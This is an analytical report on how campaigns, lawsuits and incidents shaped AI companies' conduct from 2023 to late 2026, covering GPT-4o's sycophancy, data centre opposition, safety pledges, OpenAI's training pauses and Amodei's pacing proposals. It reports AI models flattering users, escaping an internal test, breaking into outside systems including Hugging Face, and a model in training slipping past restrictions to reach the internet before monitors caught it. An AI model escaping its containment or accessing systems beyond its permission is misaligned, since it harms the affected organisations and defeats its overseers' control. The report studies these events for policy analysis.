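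Critics thought GPT-4o flattered people and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI partly agreed, and had trained GPT-5 to do this less. But a day after GPT-5 launched, Altman said paying customers would be able to use GPT-4o again, and within a week they could. He called removing it so suddenly a mistake. OpenAI also promised to make GPT-5 friendlier.

The concession used some of OpenAI's computing power and delayed its plan to replace its older models. OpenAI might have lost subscribers if it had refused, and the customers who complained were often paying ones. Some of their complaints were reasonable, since a business that relies on a model needs notice before it is withdrawn. But the concession also restored the behaviour that worried OpenAI's critics. The Raines, whose son Adam had used GPT-4o, sued the company less than three weeks later.

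In April 2025, so many users mocked a GPT-4o update for praising even terrible ideas that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The two episodes suggest that customers can get a fault fixed when they notice and dislike it, but will defend a risky feature they enjoy. A campaign about the dangers of such a model would have to persuade people who like using it.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Its fans protested again, but the company said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Roughly the same share of users pledged to join QuitGPT. OpenAI was also facing several lawsuits about GPT-4o, which made keeping it riskier than in August 2025.

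### Local opposition to data centres

People who live near a proposed data centre usually worry about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. Some want the developer to build elsewhere, and others would accept the project if the developer paid for its effects. Residents have an advantage over most AI campaigners because a developer often needs permission from local officials whom the residents elect.

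The best-known estimates of opponents' impact come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* puts the value of American projects blocked or delayed in 2025 at $156 billion or more, although the same page also gives $152 billion. Its *Q1 2026* counts another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that local opposition affected fewer projects in the second quarter.

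Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports that local opposition stopped 16 data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. The figures come from Relae, a climate company, which counts only projects that were stopped completely.

| Period | Tracker | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | 20 | $98 billion |
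| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae, stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

A few huge projects strongly affect these totals. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* shows that a single quarter accounted for more than 60% of the year's $156 billion. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the number of affected projects more than doubled while their value fell by almost a third. The number of projects is therefore a better guide to how far opposition has spread.

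Companies also do not lose the full value of a project when opponents delay it, and they can often build somewhere else. In October 2025, Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and began looking for another in the same region. Tucson's city council rejected a project linked to Amazon in August 2025, partly because of its water demand. The developer switched to air cooling and continued the project outside the city.

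*Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports a forecast that 30% to 50% of the projects due to open in 2026 would be late or might never open. The causes included limited power supplies and shortages of electrical equipment as well as local opposition. A developer that withdraws because it could not get enough electricity might blame its neighbours instead. But *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments stopped 11 of Relae's 16 projects through formal refusals or zoning bans. Public opposition is a much more convincing explanation in those cases.

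Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reports that data center developers were starting many more projects in autumn 2026 despite the cancellations.

### The pledges on power and water

Microsoft made the most detailed promises on 13 January 2026, in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*. The company promised to ask utilities to charge it enough for electricity that its data centres would not increase household bills. It also promised to return more water than it took, publish its water use by region and support local jobs and services. Microsoft said that expecting the public to pay more for electricity would be "both unfair and politically unrealistic", and that such projects succeed only when communities think they benefit.

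Microsoft has been more open than most companies about reacting to local opposition. Latitude Media's *Microsoft to pay its own way for power hungry data centers* describes companies as struggling to get support for new sites, which makes Microsoft's explanation plausible. Microsoft wanted to build faster, and paying more for electricity could help it do so.

Microsoft's promises are less expensive than they may appear. The company said it would keep paying for some grid improvements that it was already paying for. It also promised to cut its data centres' water use relative to their size by 40%, but if they doubled in size, they would still use 20% more water. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won't Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) found it unclear how the company would meet its goals.

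In March, seven companies signed a broader pledge at the White House. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) names Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI as signatories. They promised to build or buy new power supplies and to pay for the equipment needed to deliver the power. According to TechInformed, they also agreed to pay their negotiated rates whether or not they used the electricity. That commitment is the most costly because the companies, rather than households, must pay if they overestimate their needs or abandon a site.

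But nobody can enforce the pledge. By late July, 187 companies and 23 governors had signed it, yet Boak and Daly (2026) reported in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that it had done little to comfort voters. In *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*, Patel (2026) described efforts in Congress that month to put similar protections into law.

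### Which demands companies met

These campaigns usually won a smaller or less expensive version of what they wanted.

| Campaign | Demand | Main concession | Time to the concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents against OpenAI | Parental controls, age verification, an end to chats about self-harm | Parental controls, then age estimates | 5 weeks, then 5 months |
| Parents against Character.ai | Protect minors from harmful characters | No open-ended chats for under-18s | 13 months after the first lawsuit |
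| Public and press against Meta | No romantic chats with children | Deleted the rules that allowed them | Before the story appeared |
| Public and regulators against X | No sexualised images of real people | Partial restrictions on Grok | 9 days after Ofcom's first contact |
| QuitGPT against OpenAI | Stop supporting Trump and the military | New contract wording on surveillance | 3 days |
| Fans of GPT-4o | Bring the model back | Restored it for paying customers | Within a week |
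| Residents against data centres | Build elsewhere, or pay the full cost | Stopped projects, voluntary pledges | Months or years |

Companies acted fastest when they only had to change a setting or a few words. Character.ai and the data centre developers took longer but gave up more. This supports the idea that companies first meet the demands that require little of them, but there are only a handful of cases. These cases, like the boycotts that newspapers covered, probably make successful campaigns look more common than they are.

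Publicity alone made Meta delete rules that it could not defend in public, and it helped change the wording of OpenAI's contract. For larger concessions, campaigners generally needed someone with legal power to act. Character.ai excluded minors after a judge let Garcia's case continue and regulators began asking questions. X restricted its paying customers after regulators opened investigations. Local officials rejected most of the data centres that Relae counted.

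Each company in these cases made its main concession before any court ruled against it. The lawsuits both put legal pressure on the companies and generated news coverage, so it is difficult to say how much the pressure and the publicity each contributed. Companies can settle a lawsuit quietly if it gets no publicity, and without a legal threat, Character.ai might have responded to the publicity with another set of warnings, as it had in 2024.

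### Effects on catastrophic risk

Most of these concessions could not directly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because they left companies free to train more dangerous models. X's experience with Grok did not lead to a broader improvement at xAI, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's safety index six months later.

The Raines' lawsuit comes closest to a demand about catastrophic risk. The family alleged that OpenAI had cut short its safety tests of GPT-4o to release the model ahead of a rival. If courts treated rushed testing as negligence, developers would have a financial reason to test every model for longer. Longer testing could help catch dangerous abilities as well as sycophancy. But developers could also respond by testing only for harms that people are likely to sue over, such as self-harm.

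The QuitGPT campaign gave some support to the idea that customers reward a company for its principles. Anthropic accepted the loss of a government contract because it refused to help with surveillance and autonomous weapons, and people downloaded Claude in record numbers. But that same week, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. New customers either did not know about this or did not mind, so their support gave Anthropic no reason to restore the pledge.

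Opposition to data centres could slow frontier AI even if protesters don't intend this, because developers need enormous amounts of computing power for training. The effect so far is probably small, since companies have other sites and are still starting new ones. A developer short of computing power could also reserve what it has for training and offer less to its customers.

Most residents are not asking for a slowdown. On 18 July 2026, the conservative group Humans First coordinated 142 protests in 42 states. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the group opposed national and state bans and wanted each community to decide for itself. Campaigners who worry about extinction may find allies among these protesters, but they would first have to persuade them that data centres in other towns are a problem too.

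## Frontier developers from the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 calls for a slowdown

No frontier developer paused after the open letter of March 2023. In 2026, OpenAI twice paused part of its most advanced training, and the heads of competing companies called for slower progress. Accidents during the companies' own tests explain the pauses better than any campaign, but the first pause also followed from a rule that OpenAI wrote in 2023, during the first wave of public attention.

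### Promises after the 2023 letters

The letter asked for a six-month halt. Less than two months later, in May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later said beat GPT-4 on most tests. Elon Musk signed the letter in the same month that he registered a new AI company, xAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. He didn't offer this as a concession to the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail, and OpenAI kept building on GPT-4.

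Developers made several safety promises instead of pausing. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Later that month, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, told the White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts, and share information about risks. Anthropic published a safety framework in September, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

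Governments had asked for some of this directly. White House officials summoned the heads of four companies in early May 2023, several weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The British government asked developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November, and OpenAI announced the team that would write its framework less than a week before it. This sequence fits the idea that public attention influences companies mainly through governments. The March letter may have added to officials' worries, though ChatGPT would almost certainly have drawn their attention without it.

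Some of the work would have happened anyway. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and before the letter, OpenAI had already asked outside researchers to test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. The promises also required little of the companies at the time, because most concerned models that nobody had built yet. OpenAI's pledge of computing power was the main exception.

### Which promises survived

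| Promise | Made in | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a fifth of its computing power for research on controlling advanced AI | July 2023 | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 |
| Anthropic: pause training if safety measures fall behind | September 2023 | Anthropic removed it in February 2026 |
| OpenAI: hold back a model of "critical" danger until it has safeguards | December 2023 | OpenAI loosened it in 2025, applied it in August 2026 and then began to rewrite it |
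| Google DeepMind: test for listed dangers and respond to them | May 2024 | Still in place, with a weaker pledge to pause |

OpenAI's pledge of computing power lasted less than a year. Both leaders of the research team left in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised fifth. OpenAI did not publish how it divided its computing power, so outsiders could not have noticed the shortfall earlier, which made an expensive pledge easier to break.

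Anthropic's promise was more visible. When the company dropped it in February 2026, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors moved ahead. Anthropic kept an easier part of the policy and continued to publish long reports on its models' risks.

In 2025, OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar safeguards, but it kept the rule about critical danger.

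### The second wave, July to November 2026

| Date | What happened | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reports an attack; OpenAI later admits that its models did it | – |
| 28 July | More than a thousand employees of AI companies ask for tools to slow development | – |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on its next model, Astra | Time |
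| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Time and computing power |
| 1 September | OpenAI sets out the safeguards for Astra's release | Some computing power |
| 7 to 9 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic | – |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slowdown | Some secrecy, through outside evaluators |
| 18 September | Subscribers sue four developers over the slowdown statements | – |
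| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI halts training and testing of its most capable models | Time |
| Early autumn | Six companies sign a White House accord | Little |
| 9 November | Ten companies sign the Paris Call | Little |
| November | Anthropic and OpenAI release new flagship models | Nothing |

### The July incidents and OpenAI's first pause

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent after that, and within days it admitted that its models had got out of an internal test. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models had also reached four other services. Anthropic then searched its own records. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic found that its models had got into three organisations' systems, in one case as early as April. Meta disclosed an incident in August,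 according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

OpenAI explained its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. It had told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its statement shows that the attack was an important reason.

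The second reason goes back to OpenAI's safety framework, first written in 2023, which ranks how dangerous a model's abilities are. The top level is "critical". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, explains that a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It announced the slowdown the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown.

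This is the best evidence that the first wave of attention eventually led a frontier developer to change its behaviour to its own disadvantage. It also fits the research on issue cycles, in which rules and agencies created at a peak of attention outlast it. But OpenAI might have written a similar framework in 2023 without any public letters. August 2026 was also a bad time for the company to ignore its own rules, coming weeks after a public embarrassment, so a quieter month might have been a better test of how binding they were. However, Constantin reports that OpenAI had already tightened its controls in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, as its models approached the top level for biology.

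### Rival explanations for the August pause

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as partly a response to the employees' letter of 28 July. The letter may have contributed to the two-week pause, but it is less likely to have influenced OpenAI's first restrictions. OpenAI says it stopped some research uses of its frontier models immediately after the attack, which Hugging Face reported 12 days before the letter.

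OpenAI also had reason to fear losing more people. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four people who had recently left and had worked on safety or ethics there, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. OpenAI's wording also suggests that its staff influenced the decision, since the employees had called their letter "Pacing the Frontier" and OpenAI described its pause as "pacing". But managers may have preferred a milder word than "pause".

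Developers may also have been responding to expected laws. In July, members of Congress had introduced one bill that would let the government suspend work on models posing an imminent catastrophic risk, and another that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second serious incident could have frightened investors.

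Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic in the same month helps to separate these explanations. Anthropic faced the same bills and the same public, many of its employees had signed the same letter, and it was closer to selling shares. Yet on 14 August it said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI had had the more serious incident, and one of its models was close to the company's own danger limit. These two differences are the most likely reasons why only OpenAI announced a pause in August, although the comparison involves just two companies and Anthropic's managers may also have been more confident in their safeguards.

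Anthropic later moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The report mixes up two of OpenAI's statements, so its account of Anthropic may also be wrong. If it is right, Anthropic took engineering time worth $75 million a year away from product work, assuming $500,000 a year for each engineer, although reliability work also improves Anthropic's products.

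### How much the pause cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. Even $15 million is less than a thousandth of OpenAI's annual revenue. The delay probably cost much more than the investigation, but nobody outside the company knows what it would have trained in those two weeks.

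OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. If a company used half of its computing power to run monitored models, monitoring them would take another 10% of the total, a noticeable amount for developers who are short of chips. Monitoring also protects OpenAI itself, since its models had broken into its own internal systems as well as those of other companies.

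The pause was short compared with what campaigners had asked for in 2023. Nolan reports that on 28 August, ten days after announcing it, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. It is unclear whether this was the run it had put on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the critical level and described the stronger safeguards it would be released with. The framework had made OpenAI add safeguards to a dangerous model, but the model was still available within days.

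Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause was a good sign. She sees pacing as giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period. By that definition, a short pause could succeed, but judging whether it did would require knowing whether the safeguards worked. Within three weeks of Astra's approval, OpenAI had to stop again.

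### What set off the September coverage

Coxon, rather than OpenAI's pause, made extinction risk a leading public issue. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but were racing because they trusted themselves more than they trusted their rivals.

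Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings but attracted less attention. This time, two senior people still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He also pointed to the models that had got out of their tests, which made the warnings easier to believe.

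*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) traces the surge in attention to Coxon's post. Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which runs public campaigns and would have liked to claim the credit, so their account is more believable for crediting someone else.

Sources disagree on the date of the post. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) places it on Tuesday 8 September, while Fortune's report implies 7 September and the Center for AI Safety gives 9 September. OpenAI had published two statements of its own about the risks and pace of development by 8 September, according to Fortune (2026). Whichever date is correct, OpenAI had started to talk about slowing down before the resignation became a major story.

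### Whether campaigns had prepared the audience

Campaigners can reply that few people would have listened to Coxon without years of earlier work. The 2023 statement on extinction had made the subject respectable because company heads and leading scientists signed it. Journalists who covered the statement in 2023 knew whom to call in 2026. Campaign groups were also ready to use the attention, and Team Human launched that autumn.

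The argument is plausible but hard to test, because any earlier campaign can be described afterwards as preparation. One piece of evidence against it, for the recent mass campaigns, is that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was the same in June 2026 as in 2023, even though groups had begun to spend millions on advertising. If the advertisements made people more receptive to the September warnings, the effect did not show up in this measure.

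The case that persuasion among researchers mattered is stronger. People like Hubinger and Marks do safety research for a living, and donors had spent years building up that field. But much of the profession was worried before the public letters. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked about humans losing control of it. The 2023 letters therefore can't have created the worry, though they may have made it easier for employees to voice it.

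A better test would compare two similar warnings, one made where campaigners had been active and one where they had not. The September news reached many countries at once, so press coverage might allow this comparison. Until someone makes it, the events of 2026 are better evidence for the influence of insiders and accidents than of mass campaigns.

### Amodei's three proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown on 12 September. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he set out three steps:

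1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments.
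3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

He said he was writing because AI had started to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned models might do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also said he had changed his mind over the previous few months.

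The order of events partly supports him. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called in August for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. The Center for AI Safety, in its report on the July letter, had noted that AI leaders were becoming open to a collective slowdown. Company leaders were therefore moving towards this position before the September surge. But the essay appeared within a week of Coxon's post, when Anthropic was under attack. Public attention may well have determined when the essay was published, even if it did not determine what the essay argued.

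Amodei took his title from the employees' letter, but he did not think the campaigners of 2023 had been right. He wrote that a pause then would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. People who signed the March letter could answer that the extra time might have gone into laws and ways of checking compliance, which developers still lacked three years later.

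Only the first proposal, for outside evaluators, placed any burden on Anthropic alone. The evaluators might embarrass the company or leak its secrets, but they would not stop it from training models. The more burdensome steps depended on rivals or governments. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that coordination could preserve companies' commercial advantage. The simple race model predicts this kind of proposal from a company that wants less danger without falling behind.

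Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, and that limits on everyone's speed could help a leader stay ahead. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. The replies from other developers somewhat weaken the self-interest argument. Altman and Musk both responded favourably within days, although their companies would have had the most to lose from rules that protected Anthropic's lead. They may have worried about the same risks, or they may have seen that agreeing in public would do them no harm.

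### The replies of other leaders

Altman replied that he agreed with Amodei and that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He also promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. If Altman's account is accurate, these discussions began before Coxon resigned or at about the same time. Only internal records could confirm this, but OpenAI's statements in August make it believable.

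Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had argued in the Wall Street Journal that summer that it was dangerous to treat AI as so hazardous that only a few should control it. Donald Trump told reporters in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) wrote that competing developers rarely agree on something so important, but that other forces were pushing for faster development.

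### The lawsuit over the slowdown statements

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Such agreements usually hurt customers, and a subscriber might reasonably expect a slowdown to bring worse models for the same price.

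Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, because several leaders can reach the same opinion separately. But the suit complicates a joint slowdown, because companies that arrange one may end up in court, while a developer that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Amodei had already written in his essay that some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging, and the Associated Press reports that he had asked the government for a narrow exemption to allow safety talks. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

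Companies can also use the law as an excuse. It does not stop them from pausing on their own, publishing their safety test results or asking Congress to limit every developer's speed.

### OpenAI's second halt

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and contacted a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run, then decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further.

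OpenAI announced its training pause on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer involving its agents and government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, mentions that developers were under pressure from lawmakers and technology experts at the time, but OpenAI gave only a technical cause. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, dates the whole pause from 20 September to 1 October.

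The technical cause explains why OpenAI stopped the affected run, but it doesn't fully explain why the company stopped work on all of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones. Its managers may have learned in July that a small gap could lead to something much worse. They may also have expected the public and politicians to forgive very little in a week when so many people were discussing AI risk. Both explanations could be true, and the available evidence can't show how much each contributed.

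The timing rules out campaigners as the cause of the incident. The affected run stopped because OpenAI's own monitors detected a fault, not because someone outside the company found it and complained. According to the Chinese report, OpenAI's system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. Campaigners could still have influenced how much monitoring OpenAI did in September, since it had expanded this monitoring after the July attack became public.

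OpenAI lost research time rather than sales during the 11-day halt, because ChatGPT and other public products kept running. The halt's effects also continued after it ended. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to set out structured evidence of safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal use of its models that involved tools. Such rules could slow every future run a little, which may matter more than the halt itself.

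### The White House accord, the Paris Call and outside evaluators

Six American developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in early autumn. Amodei (2026) noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. The accord followed the surge in public attention, but the White House had several other reasons to act. Models had reached outside organisations' systems, the midterm elections were close, and Trump had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. Companies had good reason to sign if they wanted to avoid binding rules, or if they wanted their rivals to accept outside evaluators too.

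Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two large developers, Google and Meta, did not sign, nor did the two leading countries, the United States and China, so the agreement does little to reassure a company that its rivals will also slow down.

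The September promises about evaluators produced more visible results, as Anthropic and OpenAI both started to carry them out within about two months. Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators by November. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was starting with four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its rules cover on-site access, disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of results.

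These evaluators could help developers check one another's promises to slow down, but their usefulness depends largely on what they can see and publish. An evaluator who relies on a developer for access may hesitate to criticise it, and a developer that dislikes the findings could end a voluntary arrangement.

The idea of limiting the speed of AI development had less effect. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* made detailed proposals on cybersecurity and said that proposals for pacing would come soon. Amodei went further in November and called for a law with speed limits that would keep AI from fully taking over its own development. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he did not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

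### New models and Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic published test results for a new flagship model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the day of the Paris Call. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Neither release broke a promise, because the companies' definition of pacing allows new models as long as developers take enough time over safety. Amodei had warned that progress would still seem fast. But under that definition, outsiders can't tell a paced release from an ordinary one without knowing when the company first planned to finish the model or how much computing power it decided not to use.

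Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. It had filed confidential plans for the sale in June, before the July disclosures. Preparing for the sale may have made managers more careful to avoid a scandal, and candid warnings could protect a company if investors later complained that it had hidden the risks. But the sale also gave managers a strong reason to keep training, because buyers were paying for growth. That autumn, Anthropic issued frequent warnings, underwent some outside scrutiny and made no long halt. These incentives would produce that behaviour, but so might a sincere belief among its leaders that stopping on their own would be useless.

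Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, partly agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when this hurts it in the short term and sometimes does not, and that circumstances have at times forced its decisions. Anthropic's refusal to help the Pentagon in February supports Amodei's claim, while its removal of the pause pledge in the same week counts against it.

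The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of taking severe risks in a statement that more than a thousand people have signed, including Nobel laureates and winners of the highest prizes in mathematics and computer science. The sale went ahead and set a record. This was a poor test of whether campaigners can influence investors, because large buyers normally place their orders before the last day. Campaigners who approached these buyers in June, when Anthropic filed its plans, would have had five months to persuade them to ask for stricter safety commitments before buying.

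## Elections, lobbying and laws

Most campaigners hope to influence AI companies through governments. In California and New York, they have won laws that make developers publish more about safety, but politicians removed the parts that could have stopped a company from releasing a model. Few Americans chose a candidate because of AI in the November 2026 midterms, but the result made stronger laws more likely.

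### Whether governments follow public opinion

The best-known study of whether public opinion influences American policy is discouraging for campaigners. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002. It used old polls to estimate support for each change among middle-income people and among high-income people, recorded which powerful interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

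After accounting for the affluent and interest groups, Gilens and Page found that average citizens had little or no independent influence on policy. Policy often matched what middle-income people wanted, but apparently because richer people wanted the same thing. The affluent and business groups had a substantial effect, while mass-membership groups, which most resemble a public campaign, had hardly any.

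Other political scientists doubted the statistics. Omar Bashir used simulated data to show that the method could miss real influence by the middle class, and pointed out that the model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that most middle-income and most affluent people agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

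In a later reply to their critics, reproduced on Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page accepted that some of the criticism was sensible but still concluded that less affluent Americans have essentially no influence on what their government does. Neither they nor their critics dispute that the affluent and the middle class usually agree, which may help AI campaigners. Wealthy donors and one frontier developer, Anthropic, support some of the campaigners' demands, so lawmakers who listen only to wealthy people and companies would still hear from both sides of the AI debate.

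Averages over 1,779 proposals also hide differences between issues. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) argues that business loses power over an issue as voters start to care about it. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely follows takeover rules, and parties and parliaments mostly left them alone. Managers could then shape the rules through their expertise and through working groups that few reporters covered.

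Research on American lobbying fits this argument. American Affairs describes a study by Mark Smith that covered well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. Issues that unite business are often highly visible, which gives politicians a reason to resist.

If Culpepper is right, AI companies should do well on details that few people follow, such as fines, deadlines and definitions, and badly when a proposal becomes a public controversy. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) considers whether populism has changed this and concludes that quiet lobbying still thrives.

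### California's SB 53

California's first attempt to regulate frontier developers failed in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test their largest models, be able to shut them down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. More than 100 Hollywood figures and a similar number of AI company employees urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered models based on their size rather than how people used them.

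Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report of June 2025 recommended disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on these ideas. In August, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed certain federal or European agreements. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits that would have started in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

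Nothing suggests that Californians had become much more concerned in that year, but the law demanded far less of companies than the bill Newsom had vetoed. Developers already published safety frameworks and reports on new models, so the law mostly required them to continue. Public pressure may explain why Newsom wanted to sign some law after his veto, but the companies' objections and the experts' advice better explain which one he signed.

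### New York's RAISE Act

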